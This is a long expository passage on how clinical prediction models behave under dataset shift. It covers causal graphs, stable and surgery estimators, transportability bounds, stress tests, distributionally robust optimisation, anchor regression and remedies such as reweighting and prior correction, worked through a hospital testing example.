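An analyst can also get this answer by weighting the training data, as Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022) did in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*. Each patient's weight is one divided by the probability of the ordering decision made for that patient. Each tested patient who is sick counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and each tested patient who is healthy counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The 144 sick patients with positive results become 180, and the 16 healthy patients with positive results become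 80, so the share of positive patients who are sick is again 180/260 = 69%.

### When the training data are enough

The training data are enough to compute the surgery estimator if the graph has no hidden common causes and the data include every relevant kind of case. For example, a hospital that never tested healthy patients would have no data on false positives.

Hidden common causes can prevent the calculation, depending on where they act. In the lung cancer graph, smoking does not prevent it because aspirin does not itself affect the risk of cancer. If aspirin did, the training data could not separate its effect from smoking's and would not determine a single value for P(T | C, do(A)). Even then, the calculation can sometimes work if the unstable input affects the outcome only through another recorded variable.

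For any given graph, the ID algorithm either returns a formula that uses only the training distribution or reports that none exists. Subbaswamy and colleagues run the algorithm for every possible subset of the remaining inputs and keep the formula that predicts best on held-out training data. They prove that if this search finds nothing, no stable surgery estimator exists for that graph.

The search includes a version that ignores how common the outcome is, which is useful when the shift variable points at the outcome. In the lung cancer example, this version uses only P(C | T, A), as if cancer and no cancer were equally likely beforehand. In the hospital example, it would give 90% for a positive result whatever the prevalence. If only 1% of patients were sick and everyone got the test, the true figure would be about 8%, so this version's output is not an actual risk.

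Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the surgery estimator on simulated data from the lung cancer graph. An ordinary regression was more accurate when prescribing was close to the training conditions, but its error grew quickly as prescribing moved away from them, while the surgery estimator's error stayed low. Another method searched data from ten settings for stable inputs without using a graph. It kept all the inputs in 70% of 500 runs, even though none of them was stable.

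The team also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, using a graph they considered plausible but could not confirm. In each of two years, they tested on each season in turn after training on the other three. The surgery estimator had lower error than ordinary regression in four of the eight tests and higher error in the other four. The mixed result could reflect a wrong graph, or shifts too small to justify discarding information.

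### Stable does not mean correct everywhere

At the new hospital, doctors still test 80% of sick patients but now test 42.5% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 patients, 144 sick and 34 healthy ones test positive, so the true chance of disease after a positive result is 144/178, or 81%.

| Patient | Ordinary model | Surgery estimator | Truth at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90% | 69% | 81% |
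| Negative result | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| No test | 6% | 20% | 8% |

The surgery estimator gives the same answers at every hospital, but they are correct only where doctors test sick and healthy patients equally often. At the new hospital, a test order is still a sign of illness, though a weaker one than before, and the estimator ignores it. By contrast, a prediction made stable by dropping inputs is an actual proportion of patients, so it stays correct in every setting the graph allows, even if it is as uninformative as 20% for everyone.

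The next table compares the predictions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if sick, 0 if healthy). Lower scores are better. Prevalence and the accuracy of the test are the same throughout.

| Hospital | 20% for everyone | Ordinary model | Surgery estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.160 | 0.066 | 0.088 |
| New hospital | 0.160 | 0.082 | 0.089 |
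| Tests everyone | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| Tests only healthy patients | 0.160 | 0.249 | 0.167 |

At the new hospital, the ordinary model is still slightly better, because doctors' orders remain informative. The surgery estimator does better if the hospital tests everyone. In the last row, it does worse than predicting 20% for every patient, even though it uses more stable information.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, proved that this can happen in a graph with the same arrows as the hospital example. They also show that using all the stable information does minimise the worst-case error if the outcome's own mechanism is stable and the outcome has no direct arrow to anything downstream of its unstable effects. The hospital graph fails the second condition because the disease directly affects the test result, which is downstream of the order.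 When that condition fails, they estimate the worst-case error for different sets of stable inputs and choose the set with the lowest error.

A guarantee that holds under any change in how hospitals order tests must cover even a hospital that tests only healthy patients. No real hospital would do this, which is a reason to ask experts how far ordering could plausibly change.

### Three types of stable distribution

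Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria sort stable distributions into three types, according to how precisely each removes unstable arrows from the graph.

| Type | How it removes instability | Can the training data supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Drops inputs until no unstable path is open | Always, if a stable one exists |
| Interventional | Deletes all arrows into the unstable variable | Sometimes, depending on hidden common causes |
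| Counterfactual | Deletes or replaces a single arrow | Less often, and usually only with assumptions about the equations |

Deleting only the unstable arrows from the graph keeps more information for prediction. Suppose frailty, which the hospital does not record, makes patients more likely to have the disease and more likely to get the test. If frailty affects ordering equally everywhere and only the arrow from disease to ordering changes, a test order (O) still carries stable information about frailty. The surgery estimator, which is interventional, loses this information because it deletes both arrows into O. A counterfactual distribution can delete the unstable arrow alone. Any stable conditional distribution can also be written as an interventional one, and any stable interventional one as a counterfactual one, so the more precise types include every solution that the simpler ones offer.

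A counterfactual distribution can also replace one mechanism with another. The surgery estimator matches a model trained at a hospital that orders tests by tossing a coin. Training under some other ordering policy usually gives the lowest worst-case error, and the best policy depends on how the analyst measures error.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria compared the three types using 278,947 emergency visits to their hospital, about 2% of which involved sepsis. The unstable variable was whether doctors ordered a lactate test. The researchers reweighted the held-out patients in 100 ways to imitate hospitals with different ordering habits. The ordinary model did worse than all three stable models when sepsis multiplied the odds of a test by less than about 2.7.

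The counterfactual model had the best worst-case Brier score, though only slightly better than the interventional model's, and its score hardly changed between the simulated hospitals. The interventional model did noticeably better where sepsis patients were more likely to be tested. It also did better on log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The researchers concluded that the interventional model might be preferable on average. As in the earlier sepsis experiment, they simulated the shift in real patient data, so the experiment does not show how often hospitals differ in this way.

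All these results depend on the graph being right. If experts disagree about it, an analyst can look for a distribution that is stable in every version of the graph. This approach is safe as long as one of the versions is right.

### Predicting from causes and from effects

A model can predict an effect from its causes, such as the risk of a heart attack from age, or a cause from its effects, such as an infection from a fever. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* that the first kind of model should often transfer better.

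Two ways of detecting Alzheimer's disease can perform differently in a new population. One uses a gene variant, APOE ε4, that contributes to the disease. If the variant is more common in the new population but acts in the same way, each carrier's risk is unchanged and the model remains well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the actual rates of disease. The other uses the level of tau protein in the fluid around the brain and spine, which the disease alters. If high levels are more common in the new population, the disease may be more common too, and then a high level implies a greater risk than before. Likewise, a positive result on the hospital's test implies a greater risk where the disease is more common. If everyone is tested, a positive result means a 69% chance of disease at 20% prevalence and a 90% chance at 50%.

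Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, considers discrimination (how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones) as well as calibration. He assumes that only the frequency of the causes changes, not how they produce their effects. Under that assumption, models that predict from causes stay calibrated but their discrimination can change, while models that predict from effects keep their discrimination but lose calibration.

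This affects how to interpret a model's test results at another hospital. If a model that predicts from causes discriminates less well there, the patients there may be more alike, whereas a loss of calibration suggests that a mechanism has changed. If neither measure changes, the two hospitals may be too similar for the test to reveal much. van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models and found that discrimination varied more for models that predict future illness than for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, so this is weak support for the theory.

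Using only causes can also worsen calibration when the distribution doesn't shift. Piccininni and colleagues simulated 100,000 datasets, each with 25 variables. The models with the lowest average calibration error, 0.019, used the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The average error was 0.022 for models that used direct causes alone.

Effects aren't always less reliable after a shift, either. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an artificial example with ten causes of the outcome, an unstable variable that shares a hidden common cause with the outcome, and an effect that usually copies the outcome.

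| Inputs | Error in training setting 1 | Error in training setting 2 | Error in new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and the unstable variable | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Effect only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The effect is the best predictor in the table, but a strict test of stability would rule it out because it also depends slightly on the unstable variable. It matches the outcome at least 90% of the time in every setting, so a prediction based on it is wrong at most 10% of the time.

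### Bounds where no stable answer exists

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) defines a quantity as transportable if it has the same value in every causal model that fits both the graph and the available data. The parts used to calculate it can come from different places. For example, an analyst could take the prevalence from one hospital and the accuracy of a new analyser from another that already uses it.

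When a quantity is not transportable, it may still be possible to find a useful range for its values, which is called partial transportability. Jalaldoust and colleagues apply this idea to a predictive model's error. They consider all the causal models that reproduce the training data, keeping fixed each mechanism that has no shift variable pointing at it in the graph and letting the others vary freely. The bound is the predictive model's highest error under any of these causal models. In the hospital example, the bounds are 0.249 for the ordinary model and 0.167 for the surgery estimator, as shown in the bottom row of the Brier score table.

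In another example, a hidden common cause prevents an analyst from using data from two training settings to calculate a simple rule's exact error rate in a third setting. The rule is wrong about 11% of the time in one training setting and 6% in the other. The method gives an upper bound of about 18% on the rule's error rate in the third setting, which might be enough to decide whether to use the rule.

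The same approach can train a model. The computer finds the worst dataset that the graph allows, retrains the model to perform well on it, and repeats. Jalaldoust and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits whose colour matched the correct label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in another. When the link between colour and label was allowed to change freely, a model trained in the ordinary way had a worst-case error of about 95% because it relied on colour. Their method had a worst-case error of about 25%, the same as a model trained on grey images. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only their method had the graph.

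Bounds are most useful before any outcomes from the new setting are available. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses bounds in that case to choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case error, but shows that they add nothing once there are enough cases from the new setting to train on directly.

Some bounds are too wide to help. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), which studies the effects of actions, calls a probability partially transportable only if the bound excludes some values between 0 and 1. By that standard, the hospital graph alone does not bound the chance of disease after a positive result, because that chance is close to 0% if nearly all tested patients are healthy and close to 100% if nearly all are sick.

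Local information narrows this range considerably. The experts' answers and the order records together imply that between 160 and 200 of the 500 tested patients at the new hospital are sick. If the test is as accurate as before, the chance of disease after a positive result is between 81% and 86%. The ordinary model's 90% and the surgery estimator's 69% fall outside that range.

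## How does a range of plausible changes become a stress test?

The experts at the new hospital put the share of healthy patients tested between 25% and 60%. A stress test uses a range like this to estimate how badly a model could plausibly do.

The robustness set is the collection of future distributions considered plausible. The worst-case loss is the highest expected error the model reaches on any distribution P in that set:

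worst-case loss = max over P in the set of E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the model, ℓ measures its error on one patient, and E_P is the average over patients drawn from P.

### Stress-testing the hospital model

Suppose the model uses only the test order O, not the result. It assigns tested patients a 50% chance of disease and untested patients 5.9%. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. A prediction of 50% gives a loss of 0.693 whether or not the patient is sick. A prediction of 5.9% gives a loss of 0.061 if the patient is healthy and 2.833 if the patient is sick.

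Prevalence stays at 20% and doctors still test 80% of the sick. If they test a share q of the healthy, the average loss is:

0.16 × 0.693 + 0.04 × 2.833 + 0.8q × 0.693 + 0.8(1 − q) × 0.061 = 0.273 + 0.506q

The stable predictor, which gives everyone a 20% risk, has a loss of 0.500 whatever q is.

| Share of healthy patients tested | 20% (training) | 25% | 42.5% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.488 | 0.576 |
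| Stable predictor | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The original model is better when the hospital tests fewer than about 45% of its healthy patients, and the stable predictor is better when it tests more. The causal graph marks the test order as an unstable input in either case, so you can't choose between the models from the graph alone.

The stable predictor has the lower worst-case loss over the experts' range, where the original model's loss reaches 0.576, but the original does better on average. Because its loss rises linearly with q, the average depends only on the mean of the experts' distribution, which is about 42% and gives an expected loss of 0.484. The same distribution gives a little more than a one-in-three chance that the true rate is above 45%, the point where the two models' losses cross. A hospital that mainly fears a bad outcome could therefore reasonably choose differently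 from one that wants the best average. It would also be useful to ask the ward doctor whether staff there could end up testing more than 45% of patients who don't have the disease.

### Three ways to draw the set

In this example only one number changes, and the experts have given its range. Analysts often know less than this, and much of the research uses sets of plausible changes that take less knowledge to specify.

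The simplest set is a ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. One common distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. To calculate it, the analyst takes each type of patient, such as healthy and tested, multiplies its new share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, and adds up the results. Testing 42.5% of healthy patients instead of 20% gives a divergence of 0.104. A rise in prevalence from 20% to just under 40% gives the same figure, so any ball that includes the first change also includes the second, which the public health staff have ruled out.

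*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* limits the change to one conditional distribution. The analyst specifies which variables must keep their distribution, such as age and disease, and which may vary given those, such as test orders. The method then searches held-out data for the subgroup of a chosen size on which the model performs worst, considering only subgroups where the fixed variables have the same distribution as in the full data.

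The third way, from Thams and colleagues, is to change a named mechanism by a stated amount. This table compares the three ways for the original hospital model. Each set is just large enough to include the hospital that tests 42.5% of its healthy patients.

| Robustness set | Patients who are sick | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around the whole distribution | 33% | 55% | 26% | 0.69 |
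| Worst subgroup, with 47% of patients | 20% | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0.58 |
| Only testing of the healthy may rise | 20% | 80% | 42.5% | 0.49 |

In the first two rows, the worst hospital tests far fewer of its sick patients than the training hospital did, although the new panel should only increase testing.

A smaller subgroup makes the problem worse. Of every 1,000 patients at the training hospital, the worst fifth consists of the 40 sick patients whom doctors did not test and the 160 healthy patients whom they did. This subgroup represents a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues found the same result in their example for any subgroup smaller than 27% of patients.

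Worst-case subgroups have nevertheless passed one test on real data. The method's developers trained a sepsis model at a hospital that ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of emergency patients. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23%. Among 10,000 held-out patients from the first hospital, the worst-case subgroup containing 39% of patients also had a 23% ordering rate. The model's estimated accuracy on that subgroup roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one pair of hospitals, and the developers used the second hospital's known ordering rate to choose the subgroup size.

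In the same study, the makeup of the worst subgroup depended on which variables stayed fixed. When the researchers let all the inputs vary, the subgroup had a very different mix of ages from the real patients, but when they let only test ordering vary, the ages stayed the same. The model was also more accurate than qSOFA, a simple warning score already in clinical use, on every worst-case subgroup. For a regulator, this comparison may be more useful than the worst-case loss, because the alternative to an imperfect model is often an older score.

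### Changing a named mechanism

Thams and colleagues describe the ordering mechanism by its log-odds, η(A, Y), which can depend in any way on a patient's age A and disease Y. The probability of a test is σ(η(A, Y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. A shift function s is then added to the log-odds:

P_δ(O = 1 | A, Y) = σ(η(A, Y) + s(Y; δ)), with s(Y; δ) = δ₀(1 − Y) + δ₁Y

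The parameter δ₀ controls the change in how often healthy patients are tested, and δ₁ controls it for sick patients. When both are zero, the distribution is the same as in training. In the hospital example, which leaves out age, the experts' range corresponds to δ₀ between 0.29 and 1.79, with δ₁ held at zero.

The analyst needs no data from the new hospital to calculate the loss, because the shifted distribution contains the same types of patient in different proportions. Each training patient gets the weight:

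w = exp(s × O) × (1 + e^η) / (1 + e^(η + s))

For δ₀ = 1.084, the middle estimate, each healthy patient who got the test counts as 2.956 × 1.25/1.739 = 2.125 patients. Each healthy patient without the test counts as 1.25/1.739 = 0.719, and each sick patient still counts as one. Out of 1,000 patients, the 160 healthy ones with the test count as 340, and the 640 healthy ones without it count as 460. The weighted average loss is 0.488, as before.

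Only the mechanisms that change need their own models. Their distributions must belong to the exponential family, which covers every yes-or-no variable and many common continuous ones. The data must also include the variables involved in those mechanisms.

Reweighting works well for one yes-or-no variable, but it runs into two difficulties in larger problems. If the shift is in a continuous variable such as age, a few patients may get enormous weights, so the estimate depends heavily on chance. And when many mechanisms can change at once, finding the worst combination is a search over a surface with many peaks, which no known method solves efficiently in general. Thams and colleagues therefore replace the loss with a second-order approximation around the training distribution:

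E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g contains the slopes of the loss at δ = 0 and H contains its curvature. Both are computed from the training data as covariances between the loss and the variables whose mechanisms may change, without reweighting the data. Efficient methods can maximize this quadratic function when a single limit applies to the overall size of δ, even if the limit allows more change in some directions than others.

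For the hospital model, the approximation is 0.374 + 0.081δ₀ + 0.0243δ₀². At the middle estimate it gives 0.490 instead of the true 0.488, and at the upper end of the range it gives 0.597 instead of 0.576. For a δ₀ of 5, which means testing 97% of healthy patients, it gives 1.39 instead of 0.77, so the approximation is only suitable for fairly small changes.

Thams and colleagues tested the approximation on a model that classifies computer-generated faces as male or female. They let 31 log-odds change, such as the log-odds that an older woman is bald. Over 100 simulations, the shifts found with the approximation lowered the model's accuracy from its original 91.2% by an average of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for shifts found by searching the reweighted loss. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 simulations and took a hundredth of a second instead of about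 two seconds. Reweighting also gave an estimated accuracy of 82.1% under the worst shifts its search found, but the true figure was 88.9%, probably because the search favored shifts whose estimated accuracy was too low by chance.

*PhysioTRACE* (2026) applies a similar reweighting to models of physiological signals. It tests a model on the same held-out records under three weightings, which preserve, remove, or reverse the training association between the outcome and the records' origin. Since the model and the records stay the same, any difference in performance comes from the model's reliance on that association.

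Reweighting can't show how an image would look if it came from a scanner that is absent from the data. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) instead trained a generative model to redraw chest X-rays and mammograms as if the scanner type or the patient's recorded sex were different, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. Tests on these images predicted performance on real data from elsewhere much better than the usual method of changing brightness or contrast, which can make a model look more robust than it is. This result directly supports basing stress tests on a specific cause of change rather than on arbitrary changes to the inputs.

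### Showing the worst case to experts

An analyst's first robustness set will often include absurd cases, and it may be easier for a doctor to recognise an absurd case than to state limits on log-odds. Thams and colleagues suggest a loop:

1. Choose a shift function and limits on δ, then find the worst shift.
2. Show experts what that shift means in practice, such as the testing rates for sick and healthy patients, together with the model's loss.
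3. If the experts find it unrealistic, tighten the limits and repeat.

In a simulated example of the loop, half of a hospital's patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The model uses both whether a test was ordered and its result, and its accuracy is 75%.

| Round | Limits on the change | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All healthy patients tested, and no sick ones | 16% |
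| 2 | Log-odds for sick patients may change by at most 1 more or less than for healthy ones | Nobody tested | 50% |
| 3 | Same change in log-odds for everyone, and total testing may fall by at most 20 percentage points | 49% of the sick and 11% of the healthy tested | 69% |

A drop from 75% to 16% would probably stop the hospital from using the model, while a drop to 69% might not. The model and the data are the same in every round, so the difference comes entirely from judgements about what hospitals do.

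The rounds are imagined, and no real experts took part. The experts in the loop also see the loss while deciding what to exclude, and each exclusion can only make the model look better, so a manager who wants the model approved could keep calling bad cases unrealistic. A sensible precaution is to have experts judge the testing rates before they see the loss, and to record a reason for each exclusion.

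Thams and colleagues warn that the result may give false confidence if the set leaves out an important change. In the running example, the worst-case loss of 0.576 assumes no outbreak. If prevalence rose to 50% and doctors ordered tests exactly as before, the original model's loss would be 0.654.

### Training a model for a bounded change

An analyst can also use the robustness set to build the model. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model whose worst-case loss over the set is lowest. If the share of healthy patients tested can range from 25% to 60%, that model predicts a 25% risk for tested patients and an 11% risk for untested patients. These are the correct risks at a hospital that tests 60% of its healthy patients, which is the least favourable case in the range.

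| Share of healthy patients tested | 20% (training) | 25% | 42.5% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.678 |
| Trained for 25% to 60% | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.462 | 0.485 | 0.513 |
| Stable predictor | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The new model is better than the stable predictor everywhere in the experts' range because it still makes some use of the test order. It is worse than the original model if testing changes little, but better once the hospital tests more than about 35% of its healthy patients.

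Suppose a cautious analyst extends the range to 80%. At 80%, doctors test sick and healthy patients equally often, so the order carries no information, and the model with the lowest worst-case loss is the stable predictor. If the true rate is 42.5%, using the wider range raises the loss from 0.462 to 0.500.

A very wide set can also have no effect. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied training over balls based on the KL divergence and related distances. They proved that if the aim is to minimise the share of cases misclassified, the method essentially returns the classifier that is best for the training data. Each case is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so an adversary who can reweight cases freely puts more weight on the misclassified ones. A classifier with fewer training errors gives the adversary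 fewer misclassified cases to upweight, so its worst-case error is also lower. Hu and colleagues propose restricting the set with assumptions about the structure of the shift.

DRO has a disappointing record on real tabular data. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of training and test distributions from eight datasets, and the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were tuned mattered more than the shape or size of the robustness set. Changes in P(Y | X) were the most common shifts, although machine-learning research concentrates on changes in P(X). Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that algorithms should start from the specific shifts they are meant to handle. The comparison provides little evidence about robustness sets built from local experts' knowledge of a mechanism, which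 are chosen differently.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from the observation that real changes are seldom arbitrarily large, so protection against unlimited ones costs accuracy for little benefit. Their method needs an "anchor" A, a variable that nothing else in the system affects and that accounts for differences within the training data, such as the hospital, the year or the batch. If R is the model's error, Y minus the prediction, anchor regression minimises:

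E[R²] + λ E[(E[R | A])²]

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second penalizes errors that can be predicted from the anchor, such as predictions that are consistently too high at one hospital and too low at another. When all relationships are linear, this sum equals the worst-case squared error over all changes to A whose average squared size is at most (1 + λ) times its value in the training data. A λ of 0 gives ordinary regression, and larger values protect against larger changes.

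*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where an unrecorded social factor affects both current and later health. To use invented numbers, suppose this factor is deprivation, A, with variance 1 in training. Current ill health is X = A + noise and later ill health is Y = X + A + noise, where the noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. A model that predicts Y as b times X has an average squared error of (2 − b)² × (variance of A) + (1 − b)² + 1.

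| Model | Variance of A = 1 (training) | Variance = 3 | Variance = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (b = 1.5) | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 2 (b = 1.75) | 1.63 | 1.75 | 2.13 |
| Fully stable (b = 2) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The anchor model is the best of the three for a threefold increase in the variance of A, which is the change its λ was chosen for. For a ninefold increase, the fully stable model is better.

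According to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020), an analyst can choose the strength of protection by deciding how many times larger future changes might be than the differences already seen. An expert could probably estimate that multiple. If nobody can, the analyst can leave out one hospital or year at a time and choose the strength with the best worst-case result across those left out.

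The anchor must be recorded in the training data. If the records contain only a noisy substitute, such as postcode for deprivation, the method still runs but protects against smaller changes than the analyst intended. If half of the substitute's variance is noise, a λ of 2 covers a doubling of the anchor's variance instead of a tripling. Analysts generally can't tell from the data how noisy a single substitute is, but Oberst and colleagues show that two sufficiently different substitutes with independent noise restore the full guarantee. They also extend the method to sets of changes that are not centred on the training average, which helps when experts know the direction of a change, such as a region becoming poorer.

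### When nobody knows the direction of change

If no expert can say what will change, the analyst can turn the question round and ask how small a change would overturn a conclusion. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, find the distribution closest to the training distribution, by KL divergence, at which a chosen quantity reaches zero. The s-value is then:

s = exp(−KL divergence to that distribution)

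The s-value lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that a tiny change in the data distribution could reverse the quantity's sign, and a value of 0 means that no reweighting of the existing types of case could. Gupta and Rothenhäusler intend it mainly for ranking quantities by stability, but they suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning. They illustrate it with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with almost identical regression lines and p-values. Two have an s-value of 0, while the others have 0.465 and 0.63. In the dataset with 0.63, the points follow a curve that rises and then falls, so a shift towards larger inputs could reverse the slope.

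For the hospital, the quantity could be the stable predictor's loss minus the original model's. This difference is 0.126 in training, with an s-value of 0.97, so a very small change could make the two models equally good. At the closest hospital where they are equally good, doctors test only 57% of sick patients and 26% of healthy ones, but the experts have already ruled out a fall in testing among the sick. If only the testing of healthy patients may change, the closest hospital tests 45% of them, and the same formula gives 0.88. Both figures are above the warning level, but only the second is based on a change that anyone at the hospital expects.

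Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define s-values for a change in the distribution of one chosen variable while everything else keeps its relationship to that variable. An analyst can compare these values across variables to see which ones most need an expert's attention or more data.

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) extends the idea to a model's error. It finds the smallest disturbance, which can include corrupted values as well as a different mix of cases, that pushes the error past a chosen threshold. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes measures of this kind as more intuitive than worst-case loss because users don't have to fix the size of the set first. Users must still choose the threshold, but clinicians may find that easier because they can usually say what error rate would make a model useless to them.

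### Choosing the set from what people know

Several recent papers use knowledge of the problem to choose the size and shape of the set. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recommend training a model for each of many set sizes and plotting performance under the training distribution against robustness. The decision-maker can then see how much accuracy they would give up for each increase in robustness. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that a badly shaped set has to be larger to include the true distribution, and so also includes many implausible ones, as the ball did in the hospital example.

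*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) describes a method in which the analyst picks a variable to shift, such as patients' age, and the resulting data are kept within a set distance of the original so that the scenario stays plausible. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, explain how generative models can produce adverse scenarios that preserve the links between variables in the original data.

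The best method may depend on whether people know the size or the direction of the shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare DRO with robust satisficing. In robust satisficing, the analyst states an acceptable loss instead of a fixed set of distributions, and the method limits how fast the loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. DRO did better when the size of the shift was known but its direction was not, while robust satisficing could do better when the direction was known but the size was badly underestimated. The new hospital resembles the latter case, because everyone expects more testing and experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. However, Li and colleagues tested the methods on stock-ordering problems, so it is still unclear how useful they are for clinical models.

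*The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) deals with beliefs that are hard to quantify. A company wants to change the range of products in a shop. It has little sales data, but it believes that the local manager, who knows the customers, has not been doing badly. That belief rules out every scenario in which the manager's best past range would have been far from the best possible. Sturt plots a curve for each option, showing its guaranteed performance at every possible cutoff for "far", including the case where the belief is wrong. The company chooses after seeing the curves, so it doesn't have to set a cutoff in advance. The hospital could do the same by plotting each model's loss against the share of healthy patients tested. The ward doctors would then only need to judge which part of the plot matches their hospital.

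## How do the experts' assumptions decide which remedy to use?

After a stress test, the hospital still has to decide what to do about the model. The right remedy depends mainly on which mechanism the experts expect to change.

| What the experts expect to change | Usual remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs | Reweight the training data towards the new patients | Each patient's risk is the same as before, but a simple model should fit best where the new patients are |
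| Only how common the outcome is | Prior correction, which updates every predicted risk for the new prevalence | Sick and healthy patients look the same as before, so only the starting risk is out of date |
| A measurement | Recalibrate the instrument or harmonise the data | Converting new readings to the old scale restores the relationship the model learned |
| A practice, without a known limit | Use a stable predictor | Its predictions do not depend on the practice, however much it changes |
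| A practice, within known limits | Stress-test the model or train it for that range | The unstable input may still be worth using |
| A definition | Relabel the old cases and retrain | The old labels describe an outcome that nobody records any more |
| How the outcome itself arises | Collect new data or do not deploy | The old outcomes no longer show what the inputs mean |

Several of these changes can happen together. If the new hospital had both wider testing and an outbreak, prior correction alone would not be enough.

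*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) offers a coarser scheme. It recommends domain adaptation when the overall distribution of images changes, causal discovery when relationships between variables change, and counterfactual inference when the predictive mechanism is no longer stable. But counterfactual inference requires some description of the new mechanism, and if nobody can give one, the hospital still needs new data.

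### Reweighting and prior correction

If each patient's risk is unchanged, reweighting the training data helps mainly when the model does not describe that risk correctly for every kind of patient. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, has to be wrong somewhere, and reweighting reduces its errors for the patients the model will be used on.

*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations by Steingrimsson and colleagues in which weighting barely helped correctly specified models but substantially reduced the error of misspecified ones. In another study in the review, Gao and colleagues used weighting to detect sepsis. It consistently improved discrimination but did not always improve calibration.

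Weighting also works only if every kind of person has some chance of appearing in the data. To undo the selection in the earlier asthma example, Butler and colleagues suggest weighting each patient by one divided by their probability of admission, which requires data on people the hospital did not admit. In the simplified version, 810 of the 1,000 people had neither condition and no chance of admission, so the hospital data include none of them to weight. The alternative is to rely on expert knowledge that the two conditions are unrelated in the general population.

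Prior correction is simpler and needs no retraining. If prevalence changes from p to p′, the analyst updates each patient's odds of disease:

new odds = old odds × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)]

When prevalence rises from 20% to 50%, the overall odds rise from 0.25 to 1, so the correction multiplies each patient's odds by 4. A tested patient's odds go from 1 to 4, which is a probability of 80%, and an untested patient's go from 0.0625 to 0.25, a probability of 20%. Both probabilities are exactly right if only prevalence has changed.

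Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for a change in prevalence can severely damage calibration if the real cause is a change in the images. Harmonising images from different scanners, meanwhile, does nothing about a change in prevalence.

### Measurements and definitions

Knowing how a measurement changes can make the remedy easy. Butler and colleagues give the example of electroencephalography, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The reference voltage tends to drift, adding a similar error to the readings from nearby regions. Technicians can largely remove this error by subtracting one electrode's reading from another's, or by subtracting the average reading from each.

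Relabelling after a definition changes is possible only if the old records contain the information the new definition requires. For example, a hospital needs past measurements of organ function to relabel Sepsis-2 cases under Sepsis-3. If it did not take those measurements, it has to collect new cases.

### Recalibrating only after finding the cause

Once analysts have outcomes from a new hospital, they can recalibrate a model by adjusting its predicted risks to match those outcomes. The simplest version adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds. Prior correction does this too, but analysts calculate the amount from the change in prevalence.

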